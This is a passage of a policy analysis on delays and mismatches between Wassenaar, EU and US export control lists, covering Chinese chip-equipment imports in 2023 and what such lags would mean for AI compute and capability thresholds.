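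Differences could also disappear quickly. On 6 September Japan matched only four of the table's original 24 rows, all related to chipmaking equipment. Eleven days later it gained recognition for quantum computers and several other items, probably because a new Japanese rule had taken effect. The Netherlands was missing from the first version, though it had controlled chipmaking equipment for more than a year. It was added on 2 December with a match in every row.

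The table has some flaws. It dates several partners' eligibility for one software entry to 27 August 2024, before the licence exception existed. It also lists France twice for another software entry, and the second mention was probably meant to be Slovenia. One more row, which the French figure above excludes, seems to contain a similar error.

A more serious problem is that EU members can rely on one another's lists under Article 10. A state that does so may control an item without having its own entry for BIS to recognise. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of Proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2025) records that several delegations wanted to explain this to the Americans in December 2024. The table may therefore understate how many EU states had equivalent controls.

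### National lists inside the single market

The European Commission publishes a compilation of member states' national control lists. The first edition, published on 20 October 2023, covered two member states, and the July 2026 edition covered three. Spain's list included chipmaking and inspection equipment, quantum computers and surveillance systems. The Dutch list concentrated on chipmaking equipment, and Finland's covered high-performance chips such as GPUs and TPUs, the main types of AI chip.

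Many more states had acted in between. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists seven with national controls on emerging technologies: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. The American table adds Denmark and Slovenia. Some of these states probably dropped their own entries once the EU list covered the same items. The Netherlands announced changes to its list on 24 November 2025 and applied them retroactively from 15 November, the day the EU list took effect. In the nine days between, Dutch exporters would have found both sets of controls in the published rules.

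National lists also differed in purpose. A list Lithuania adopted in June 2023 banned exports of aircraft engines, machinery and electronic devices, identified by customs code. It was meant to limit the ability of hostile states to wage war in Ukraine, not to carry out proposals that had failed in Wassenaar.

The White Paper found several weaknesses in this system. A state did not have to consult the others before adopting a list, even though the Commission would have to defend the measure if another country challenged it at the World Trade Organization. The state also could not find out whether others were applying its controls. Most members used or planned to use the compilation through catch-all powers, telling individual exporters privately that they needed a licence, so an exporter the authorities overlooked might never learn of the requirement.

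Goods also move freely within the EU. In the Commission's example, a Spanish company needs a licence to export a product from Spain to a country outside the EU, but it can sell the product to a customer in a member state without that control, who can then legally export it. This objection to separate national action is stronger inside the EU than elsewhere, because a sale from Spain to France does not pass through a customs border.

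The Commission was right about the loophole, but it did not show how often anyone used it. The national lists still had some value because a few countries make most of the sensitive equipment. The best-known example is the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, used to print circuit patterns on chips. A Dutch control on those machines covers most of the risk in the country where they are made, even if eighteen other member states have no equivalent.

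### A way around the veto

The White Paper proposed adding the blocked items directly to Annex I so that all 27 states would have the same controls. Under this proposal, the Commission could either propose an ordinary law for Parliament and the Council to adopt, or use a delegated act if the member states first confirmed that they had made international commitments to control the items.

Member states spent more than a year deciding. The Council's working party compared two options in October 2024 and continued the discussion on 17 December. According to the minutes, all member states considered new controls urgent, but several wanted enough time for technical work on the proposed lists. On 23 May 2025 the states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments. The Commission then used the delegated-act procedure, and the new controls took effect 176 days after that notification.

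The process from White Paper to law took 661 days, and the states took 485 of those days (73%) to agree. This period is comparable to a regime's decision lag, except that it began after Wassenaar had already spent time on the proposals. The EU had avoided Russia's veto, but the new method still required 27 governments to agree.

The resulting controls are in the 500 series of Annex I, where a 5 as the third character of an entry's number, as in 4A506, marks an EU-only addition. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists these entries alongside the ordinary changes. They cover items including quantum computers, metal powders for 3D printing, equipment for etching and depositing layers on chips, and scanning electron microscopes. The parameters can be quite narrow. One entry covers cooling systems only if they can provide at least 600 microwatts of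 cooling at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours.

The member states made a second set of commitments on 15 April 2026. According to the National Law Review, the resulting entries cover more AI chips, several tools for extreme ultraviolet lithography and two kinds of machine for cleaning individual wafers. Other entries cover items that have little to do with semiconductors, such as heat-resistant ceramics and signal libraries for equipment that counters roadside bombs. The states also added 3D printers for explosive and propellant devices, a category close to the one on Spain's national list. These controls took effect on 20 November 2026, 219 days after the notice, a longer delay than when the method was first used.

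### The doubt about Article 17

The Commission may not have had the power to do this. Article 17 allows it to amend Annex I in line with commitments that states have "accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes" or by ratifying treaties. On a narrow reading, a state accepts a commitment as a member of Wassenaar only when Wassenaar takes a decision, so EU states that supported a failed proposal cannot turn it into a Wassenaar commitment by agreeing among themselves.

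The Commission's White Paper gives this reading some support. It stated in January 2024 that the EU had no legal provisions for uniform controls independent of the regimes, except in very limited areas. Article 17 had not changed by September 2025, when the Commission used it to add items that no regime had adopted. Lawmakers had also justified delegating list changes in 2014 partly on the grounds that the changes only had to match what the regimes had already decided.

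The Commission answers in its memorandum to the 2025 act that Article 17 includes commitments states have made as members of Wassenaar, even if the items are not yet on Wassenaar's list. It repeated this view in its July 2026 *Report on the delegation of power to adopt delegated acts*. The wording allows this reading, since Article 17 refers to commitments that states have accepted, not to lists that a regime has adopted. The White Paper had anticipated it by making the delegated-act route depend on new international commitments.

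Descriptions of the commitments vary on this point. The Brussels Times, reporting the Commission's announcement in 2026, placed them "within the Wassenaar Arrangement". The University of Liège described the 2025 additions as responses to risks on which the regimes could not agree unanimously but which EU states had endorsed. An outsider cannot easily settle the matter, because the summary of amendments names the published regime documents that contain the ordinary changes of 2025 but names none for the additional commitments.

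The 2025 act refers to commitments that the member states "have all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", which looks odd because Cyprus is not a member. This is a weak objection, however, because ordinary Wassenaar decisions also bind Cypriot exporters through Annex I.

The Commission's reading seems defensible but strained. It prevents the Commission from adding items on its own initiative, which is an important limit. But if any joint promise by the member states counts as a commitment under Article 17, the reference to international regimes has little effect. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) quotes a European Parliament research briefing according to which many experts saw the move as a sign that the EU was consolidating its powers over export controls.

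Neither Parliament nor the Council blocked the 2025 or 2026 act. That shows political acceptance, but an exporter could still challenge an entry in court. If the challenge succeeded, the EU might have to use ordinary legislation instead, which took 627 days for the 2012 update.

### AI chips on two lists

AI chips show the difference between the American and European lists in numbers. Both use Total Processing Performance (TPP), which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) defines as follows:

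TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can theoretically perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula has a 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count this as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest number being multiplied. The exporter adds up the results for all processing units on the chip and, if the chip can work with several bit lengths, uses the highest total.

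A chip that performs 375 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 375 × 8 = 6,000. This is just enough to fall under the EU's 2025 control.

The regulation gives this example and a second one, which is wrong. It states that a chip can also reach 6,000 with 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits, but 300 × 16 is 4,800, which is the American limit. The correct figure would be 375 trillion. Somebody seems to have adapted the American explanatory note to the higher European limit and changed only one of its two examples.

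Performance density measures computing power per unit of chip area. It is the TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres, counting only logic dies made with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors. A density limit can catch smaller advanced chips that a buyer might combine to replace a large one.

| Announced or in effect | List | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 (announced) | United States | Performance equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800, with a data link of at least 600 gigabytes per second |
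| 17 October 2023 (announced) | United States | TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 |
| 15 November 2025 (in effect) | EU | TPP of at least 6,000 |
| 20 November 2026 (in effect) | EU | Also TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000 with a density of at least 5.92, for data centres |

The American rule of 2023 also had a lower tier for less dense data-centre chips, which has no counterpart on the EU list.

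Only one pair of figures matches exactly, the limit of 1,600 with a density of 5.92. It appeared in the American rule on 17 October 2023 and took effect in the EU on 20 November 2026, 1,130 days (37 months) later. The gap is a month shorter if counted from the day the American limit took effect. The EU's first AI-chip limit also came about 37 months after the first American one, but it was more lenient.

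The gap could be longer for an individual chip. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die of 826 square millimetres. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. The October 2022 US rule covered it. The EU's 2025 limit was too high to cover it, so EU law did not control it as an AI chip until November 2026, more than four years after the US announcement.

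European traders still faced limits on where they could send A100s, because American controls also apply when a company re-exports such chips from another country. Finland's national list covered some AI chips, too. But there was no common EU entry that a European government could use to enforce its own law against a shipment without relying on the United States.

The limits still do not match completely. The American limit of 2023 covers a gaming graphics card with a TPP of 5,000, but the EU's does not, because the new European band applies only to items designed for data centres. The EU control also excludes a data-centre chip with the same TPP if its density is below 5.92. Such a chip would need more than 844 square millimetres of advanced logic dies, so this exception probably matters less.

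### How much of the gap was delay?

The legal procedure accounts for only a small part of the 37-month gap for the matching chip limit. The EU states made their commitment 911 days after the American announcement, and the Commission's procedure then took 219 days, or 19% of the total. Halving the time for a delegated act would have shortened the gap by less than four months.

Russia's veto explains some of the other 911 days, since it blocked the usual route. It does not explain why the EU states chose a limit of 6,000 in May 2025. The American figures had been public for 19 months by then, and the faulty example suggests that the drafters knew them. The difference was now a choice, which the states partly reversed a year later. They may have wanted to start with the most powerful chips, or been unable to agree on more.

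For other items, the delay caused by the veto is easier to estimate. One member state told the Council's working party in December 2024 that its coming national controls would follow proposals that Wassenaar had failed to adopt in 2023. If the 2023 plenary had accepted those proposals, they would presumably have been in the EU update of 8 November 2024. Any that entered the 500 series in November 2025 did so 372 days after that update. The veto and the work needed to get around it therefore delayed EU controls on those items by about a year.

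In the United States, the veto may not have caused any delay. BIS put the separate controls, which Wassenaar had not adopted, into force 281 days after the November 2023 plenary. A year later, the rule for the changes that the plenary had approved was still on the regulatory agenda.

Other differences would have existed without Russia. The Netherlands restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023 after, as SIPRI notes, close coordination with the United States. Yet in October that year the United States extended its controls to two older series of lithography machines that only ASML made. Bora and Rueda (2025) explain that it raised the limit on overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine aligns the layers of a chip, from 1.5 to 2.4 nanometres. Smaller values mean greater precision, so the change brought less precise machines under control. The Dutch had updated their list four months earlier,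 before the new American limit existed, so the difference was not due to slow Dutch adoption. American officials thought that commercial interests were weakening Dutch resolve.

Governments also disagree about who should decide. Bora and Rueda quote the French and German defence ministers as saying that "the Commission has no role to play" in export controls. Both countries still joined the May 2025 commitments, so they were able to accept common entries without accepting a larger role for the Commission.

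The change of administration in Washington has made coordination harder. In March 2025, according to SIPRI, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced staff contacts with foreign governments. The EU has begun to revise its separate controls on its own timetable. In November 2026 it kept quantum computers on its list but narrowed the related technology controls. These now cover technology for developing and producing qubit devices and control and measurement components, but no longer cover technology for developing and producing the complete computer.

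## What happens during the delay: trade figures and exporters' accounts

A difference between members' lists harms security only if buyers take advantage of it. GAO warned in 2002 that buyers could turn to the member slowest to update its list, but did not measure whether this happened.

Licensing records do not cover sales made before a country adopts a control, because its exporters do not yet need a licence that could be approved or refused. American officials showed GAO's auditors how to search the Nuclear Suppliers Group's records of refused exports for signs that a country was trying to buy controlled items from several members, and some buyers evidently do try one supplier after another. But sales from a country that has yet to adopt a control appear only in customs statistics, which sort goods by type of machine and not by the parameters in a control list.

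Chipmaking equipment in 2023 is about the best case available for a test, because few countries make it and the controls have clear dates.

### The understanding of January 2023

The United States had restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. On 27 January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed to do the same, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023). This was a plurilateral control, which a smaller group of states adopts in parallel without the consensus of a whole regime. The governments did not announce the agreement at the time. Madhani (2023) reported it for the Associated Press from one unnamed source and wrote that the timing was unclear.

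In March both governments confirmed that rules were coming. CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains in *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* that both countries' export laws were largely tied to the Wassenaar list, which complicated the work. The first date below also comes from CSIS. The two dates for the Dutch rule come from ASML's *Annual Report 2023*, and the date for the Japanese rule comes from Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*.

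| Date | Step | Days since the understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | Dutch trade minister informs parliament | 40 |
| 30 June 2023 | Netherlands publishes its rule | 154 |
| 23 July 2023 | Japanese rule takes effect, covering 23 types of equipment | 177 |
| 1 September 2023 | Dutch rule takes effect | 217 |

Both countries were faster than the EU usually is with a Wassenaar decision. But the Dutch rule did not stop shipments on 1 September. It required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print circuit patterns through a thin film of water, starting with the NXT:2000i. On the day the rule took effect, ASML said it already had licences to ship these machines until the end of the year (Global Times, *ASML obtains licenses to continue chip tool export to China*, 2023). Shortly before a licence for two of the models expired, the Dutch government partly revoked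 it, which affected a small number of Chinese customers (ASML, *Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024). For most customers, then, the machines remained available for about 11 months after the understanding.

### What China bought

Hsiao's figures come from Chinese customs and cover equipment for making integrated circuits. The table lists the countries in the order their controls took effect.

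| Supplier | Controls in effect | Chinese imports, 2022 | Chinese imports, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2022 | $2.97 billion | $2.85 billion | −4% |
| Japan | 23 July 2023 | $5.89 billion | $7.52 billion | +28% |
| Netherlands | 1 September 2023 | $2.56 billion | $7.24 billion | +182% |

The later a country's controls took effect, the more its sales grew, which is consistent with GAO's warning. But three countries are a very small sample, and the American figure is misleading because American toolmakers also ship to China from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and Chinese customs did not count those machines as American.

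Chinese chipmakers could not have responded to the American controls by switching from American to Dutch lithography machines, because American companies do not make comparable ones. Dutch sales could have grown because customers wanted the machines before the Dutch rule took effect, or for reasons unrelated to it.

The timing within the year gives some support to the idea of a rush. In the last quarter of 2022, before the understanding, Dutch equipment exports to China were 44% lower than a year earlier, according to Nikkei figures that DIGITIMES repeated. Chinese imports of Dutch lithography machines then rose by 65% in the first seven months of 2023, to $2.58 billion, as Shen (2023) reported in the South China Morning Post. From July to September, China's lithography imports from all countries were nearly four times those of a year earlier, according to TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making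 equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023).

China's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands in November 2023 were ten times as high as a year earlier, according to TechNode's *China's chip-making equipment imports from the Netherlands surge tenfold in value* (2023). Part of that increase comes from low imports in November 2022. If imports that month were down 44% from a year earlier, like the rest of the quarter, then imports in November 2023 were five to six times as high as in November 2021.

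Japan's figures are harder to attribute to its deadline. Chinese imports of Japanese equipment grew fastest in July, the month the Japanese rule took effect, and in December, more than four months later. Buyers in December cannot have been rushing to beat that rule, since it already applied, but they may have feared another one.

The Dutch increase came mostly from more expensive machines. China imported 244 pieces of Dutch equipment in 2023, up from 186 in 2022, while the average price rose from about $14 million to $30 million. At the 2022 average price, the extra machines would have added only $0.8 billion of the $4.7 billion increase. Customers hurrying to get advanced machines could have produced this pattern, as could customers finally receiving immersion machines they had ordered for less advanced chips. Customs data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include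 the model or order date.

### A rush, or old orders?

TrendForce reported that China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML, which knows when its customers placed their orders, said it was catching up on earlier ones. In Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), ASML's chief executive told investors that Chinese customers had placed most of that year's orders in 2022. For two years ASML had filled well under half of their orders because worldwide demand exceeded supply. When customers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, it sent more machines to China.

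ASML had reasons to prefer this account. It suggested to investors that the company was working through a real backlog, and to governments that customers were not racing to beat the rules. But Jan-Peter Kleinhans, an analyst at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, gave a similar account. He estimated ASML's delivery time at about 18 months, so customers would have ordered the machines shipped in late 2023 in the second or third quarter of 2022, before the Dutch had agreed to anything and mostly before the American controls.

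The 18-month wait for delivery also limited how buyers could use the delay. A company that ordered a machine the day after the understanding would have received it in July 2024, long after the Dutch licences had run out. The delay therefore helped mainly customers who had already ordered. New orders for equipment with a shorter delivery time could still have arrived before the deadline. TechNode put the usual delivery time for chipmaking equipment at six months to a year.

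Most of what China bought was probably not subject to the new Dutch rule. ASML's finance chief expected the Dutch rule and newer American restrictions to affect 10% to 15% of its Chinese sales in 2024, according to TrendForce's *Despite U.S. Semiconductor Export Restrictions, ASML Reports Doubling of Revenue Share* (2024). If the affected sales made up the same share of China's Dutch imports in 2023, they were worth between $0.7 billion and $1.1 billion. Even if China had bought none of those machines in 2022, they would explain less than a quarter of the increase. But the estimate is ASML's, and the share could have been higher in 2023, when customers had a deadline.

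Factory building explains some of the rest. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (David and Stewart, 2024) links the record imports of 2023 to China's expansion in chips with features of 28 nanometres or larger. Most equipment for making these chips was still legal to export. The paper also reports that total equipment imports were lower in the first half of 2023 than a year earlier and rose sharply only in the second half. Steady factory building alone would not produce such a jump, but clearing a backlog of orders when other customers postponed their deliveries could.

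### Buying ahead of controls nobody has announced

Customers can also buy early because they expect further controls, even when they do not know which machines will be restricted next. In early 2023, the South China Morning Post quoted a buyer in Tokyo who said some Chinese companies were ordering more than their production plans required, partly because they feared new restrictions. The newspaper added that there was little hard data to confirm this.

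CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* considers early buying the most likely explanation for the rise in foreign toolmakers' sales to China. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another toolmaker, ASM, said that Chinese customers were still digesting what they had bought, and that August a Lam Research executive described inventory stocking. CSIS concluded that many of the machines had probably not yet been installed. CSIS also reports that Huawei stockpiled American chips equivalent to several years of demand before the United States closed gaps in earlier controls, but gives no quantities for comparison.

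ASML's finance chief later rejected the idea of stockpiling, arguing that the machines ASML ships are in chip factories (Sterling and Vifflin, 2025, *ASML plays down Chinese tool stockpiling, impact of rare earth restrictions*). A group of American lawmakers, who wanted tighter controls, thought Chinese firms were clearly buying more than the country needed. If the machines are in factories, they are not being stored unopened, but the factories could still have bought them two years early.

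*Microchips Manufacturing Equipment Global Market 2024*, a commercial compilation of trade data, puts China's purchases at 20.3 for the first nine months of 2024, apparently in billions of dollars, and at 24.8 for all of 2023, so the monthly average rose by about 9%. These totals include equipment that no country restricted, so purchases of the newly controlled machines may well have fallen. But the increase is more consistent with factory building and a general fear of further controls than with a rush to buy before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect in 2023, after which imports should have fallen.

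That fear was justified when the American extension of October 2023 reached two older series of ASML immersion machines for certain Chinese factories. The Netherlands took over licensing these machines in September 2024, as ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains. This time the government published the rule one day and applied it the next, so customers had no time to react. However, many of the customers that most worried the Americans had already been cut off for almost a year.

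The delay in 2023 therefore did some harm by the three governments' own standard, because ASML could keep supplying machines they had agreed to restrict. It probably caused only a minor part of that year's increase in sales, but even a few machines can matter for a long time. ASML reports that 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so a machine that arrived during those 11 months could be making chips in the 2040s if its owner can still get parts and service.

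### What exporters complain about

Exporters worry more about rules that differ between countries than about what buyers gain from the delay. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, responded to the Commission's 2024 White Paper by asking for more coordination, citing individual national lists and the "current dysfunctionality" of bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement.

According to Bora and Rueda, the Commission had already found in 2011 that one member state might prohibit or greatly delay an export that another allowed freely. They warn that such differences encourage forum shopping, in which a company arranges its exports through the most lenient country. In the negotiations over the 2021 regulation, the Commission wanted to change the time limits for processing licences, but the member states reduced this to a mention in the preamble. ASML is among the companies that support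 reform.

These accounts are good evidence that the differences exist and that companies dislike them, but not of how much business anyone lost. Trade associations want fewer burdens for their members, and the Commission has long wanted a larger role in export controls, so both have reason to emphasise the problem.

Differences between the lists also create work when no licence is needed. A company that ships the same product from Germany and the United States has to classify it under both lists, and again whenever either list changes. If the EU adopts a Wassenaar change a year or more before the United States, the company has to keep two different classifications on file in the meantime. A large manufacturer can employ specialists for this, while a small one may have to pay a consultant.

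When countries adopt controls at different times, some companies can avoid the worst effects by moving production. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales in China were 1.5 times equipment exports from the United States to China in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way around controls that covered only shipments from the United States. The three companies' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 through 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). By acting before its allies, the United States seems to have taken more business away from American factories than from the companies that own them.

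### When a relaxation arrives late

The December 2025 plenary raised several limits because it no longer considered the less powerful products worth controlling. EU exporters had to wait 351 days, until 20 November 2026, to benefit. The products affected include continuous-beam industrial lasers with wavelengths around one micrometre. The National Law Review gives the old and new limits.

| Product | Licence needed above, until 19 November 2026 | Licence needed above, from 20 November 2026 |
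|---|---|---|
| Single-mode laser, general limit | 1 kW | 2 kW |
| Multimode laser, efficiency above 18% | 1 kW | 3 kW |
| Other multimode laser | 2 kW | 3 kW |
| Rechargeable battery cell | 350 Wh/kg | 500 Wh/kg |

A single-mode laser's beam can be focused to a finer point than a multimode laser's. Efficiency here means the share of the electricity that comes out as light. Lower limits still apply to single-mode lasers with a very narrow range of wavelengths, and some multimode lasers with poor beam quality are exempt up to 40 kW.

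A German company that found a customer in South Korea for an ordinary 1.5 kW single-mode laser in January 2026 would have needed an export authorisation to ship it before late November. Wassenaar's members, including South Korea, had already agreed that the laser did not need a control. If the customer had been in Japan or the United States, the company could probably have used EU001, the Union general export authorisation, which covers most listed goods going to nine close partners and Liechtenstein but does not cover exports to South Korea.

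The cost of the delay therefore depends on where companies sell. Estimating it would require the number of licences that national authorities handled during those 351 days for products the plenary had already freed from control, and some idea of how many customers went elsewhere. The National Law Review expects the changes to reduce licensing for a range of industrial products but gives no such numbers. The legal texts show that the licence requirement stayed in force for almost a year after its justification had ended, but they don't show that this cost exporters much.

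The same EU update also tightened the control on automated synthesizers that build DNA and RNA. These machines now need a licence if they can make continuous chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500. Until November 2026, a buyer outside the EU could get a machine that makes chains of up to 1,000 bases without an EU licence, unless a catch-all or national control applied. Buyers who got one before the change can keep using it.

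The laser company's licence requirement ended on the day the new list took effect, although a customer lost to a competitor may not come back. During the delay, licensing offices can approve exports of products that a plenary has decided to decontrol, but they cannot recall a machine that has already left the country. If officials have time to prepare only part of a package early, this is a reason to begin with new controls on long-lasting equipment.

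## What these delays would do to AI thresholds

The size of the largest AI training run grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold based on it can be badly out of date when it takes effect. If a quantity grows by a factor of g every year, then over a lag of L months it grows by this factor:

growth during the lag = g^(L/12)

The EU's 2026 list update took effect 351 days, or about 11.5 months, after the plenary. A quantity that quadruples every year grows 3.8-fold in that time, 11-fold in 21 months and 72-fold in 37 months.

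Three kinds of AI threshold are in use or under discussion: a chip's performance, the computation used in a training run, and a model's measured capability. Only the chip limits are export controls, so the calculations for the other two show what would happen if states agreed on them the way they agree on Wassenaar's lists.

The total lag has to include the decision lag, because a state picks its threshold when it makes the proposal. If a state uploads a proposal in March and the plenary adopts it that December, the decision lag is nine months. The EU then needs about 12 more, for a total of about 21 months. If the experts use all three years that their unwritten rule allows, the plenary adopts the proposal after 33 months and the total is about 45.

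### Growth rates and forecasting errors

The research institute Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It also reports that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and that the performance a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year. The last column below uses the fivefold rate, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

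| Total lag | Example | Chip performance per dollar | Computing power sold | Training compute (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 months | EU update of 2026, without the decision lag | 1.5× | 2.4× | 4.7× (3.8–5.6×) |
| 21 months | Proposal adopted in its first year | 2.0× | 5.0× | 17× (11–23×) |
| 37 months | Longest EU implementation lag | 3.4× | 17× | 143× (72–251×) |
| 45 months | Proposal adopted in its third year | 4.5× | 31× | 418× (181–828×) |

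The range widens with the lag because an error in g compounds. After one year, the estimate for sixfold growth is 1.5 times the estimate for fourfold growth. It is twice as high after 21 months and 4.6 times as high after 45 months.

Suppose the largest training run in March 2027 uses 10^27 operations, and states want a limit that will equal the largest run when it takes effect 21 months later. If they expect fivefold growth a year, they have to propose a limit of 1.7 × 10^28 operations. If growth turns out to be fourfold, no developer reaches the limit until about three months after it takes effect. If growth is sixfold, the first developer passes it about two months before. With a lag of 45 months, developers would reach the limit about seven months after it takes effect if growth is fourfold, and about five months before if growth is sixfold.

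Errors of this size seem tolerable. Proposing the current figure of 10^27 without forecasting would be much worse, because the largest run would be 17 times the limit on the day the limit took effect. But the calculation assumes that growth stays within Epoch AI's range, and the trend can change.

### Chip performance

Limits on chips go out of date most slowly. Total Processing Performance (TPP) measures the speed of a single chip, and performance per dollar is only a rough substitute for it. But the AMD server processors compared earlier improved at a similar rate, doubling in performance about every 22 months. At either rate, a manufacturer whose ordinary chip has a TPP of 3,000 when a state makes its proposal could be selling one with about 6,000 when the EU rule takes effect 21 months later. Negotiators who wanted to leave such chips uncontrolled would have to propose roughly twice the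 current figure, much as they did for computers.

However, governments may not want to raise the limit as chips get faster. If they aim to deny a country any chip above a certain speed, they can leave the limit where it is. It will then cover more products each year, so exporters will file more licence applications and lose more sales.

Clusters still weaken a fixed limit on chips, as they did limits on computers. The total computing power sold is growing faster than performance per dollar, so there are more chips to combine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists combining weaker chips among the things that export controls are supposed to prevent but cannot currently detect.

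A threshold for whole clusters would cover this directly. An American executive order of October 2023 required cloud companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough networks. Reaching that speed takes about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips doing 16-bit calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after about 15 months.

### Training compute

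The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer then has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 50 times the European threshold and five times the Californian one. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes only 17 months to cover the tenfold difference between the two thresholds.

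Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly, because the current one covers more models as computing grows. But since June 2026 the AI company Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on a Chinese technology site.

Anthropic's reason is that developers now need less computation to build a capable model. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so the company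 was not obviously arguing in its own interest.

The disclosure worried people who hope to control AI through computing power. Some proposals would let developers share better algorithms openly, assuming that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN took the news as a sign that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous or already were. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depended on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities needed. He also pointed out that the word "most", applied to Claude models, left room for the strongest ones to have used more than 10^26.

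Epoch AI's dashboard has no growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, but Nesov's guesses can illustrate its effect. Nesov supposed that Anthropic had needed 3 × 10^26 operations for one of its strongest models and that new methods had since cut the requirement to a third. If methods improved that much every year, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations after one year and about 4 × 10^25 after 21 months. The requirement would fall to 10^25 after about 37 months.

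The actual rate is hard to determine because some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A regulator who measured progress on small models would then underestimate it at the larger sizes that matter.

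Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it reason longer before it answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that such reasoning drastically increases capabilities. A limit on training compute does not cover this computation, because it takes place when someone uses the model.

Whether regulators should raise or lower a training threshold therefore depends on its purpose. They would have to raise it fivefold every year to cover only the few largest runs, but lower it, threefold a year in the illustration, to keep covering any model with a particular dangerous capability. Starting from the same level, the two thresholds would differ 15-fold after one year and more than 100-fold after 21 months. A faster procedure would help with either purpose, but a single threshold still could not serve both.

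### Who can change the number

The EU can revise its threshold without a new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that the AI Act lets the Commission update the threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act, the kind of rule it uses for Annex I. Ansari observes that Article 51(3), which grants this power, contains no formula for automatic adjustment. The Commission had apparently not changed the number by April 2026, when Ansari still gave it as 10^25 and criticised it as static.

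The Commission does not have to wait for a regime such as Wassenaar to decide first, but its own preparation could still take a long time. The 2025 update of Annex I entered into force 68 days after adoption and 345 days after the plenary. Training compute that grows fivefold a year rises by 35% in 68 days and 4.6-fold in 345. If the Commission handled the AI threshold on a similar calendar, most of that growth would occur before it adopted anything.

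Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the thresholds, and that regulators have the power to act quickly on its advice. The panel would lower a threshold when a developer reached a given score on broad capability tests with less computation than the previous best model needed. It would not use the tests themselves as the threshold, because evaluators may not know which dangers to test for. This seems sensible, but the panel could correct the threshold only after a developer had built the more efficient model and somebody had learned how much computation it took. Developers usually keep that figure secret, and Ansari notes that no government can check it independently.

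### Measured capability

A threshold could instead apply to test results. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Because the index rises by a fairly steady number of points, the drift is 14 × L/12 rather than a power of g, or about 13 points over 11.5 months, 25 over 21 months and 43 over 37 months.

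The rate behind those figures has already changed once, so they are harder to manage than they look beside a 143-fold increase in computation. The index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024. If the newer rate is 14 points a year, the older one was about seven. A regulator who relied on the older rate would have expected a rise of about 13 points over a 21-month lag that began after the change. The actual rise would have been about 25 points, leaving the threshold out of date by another ten months of progress at the newer rate.

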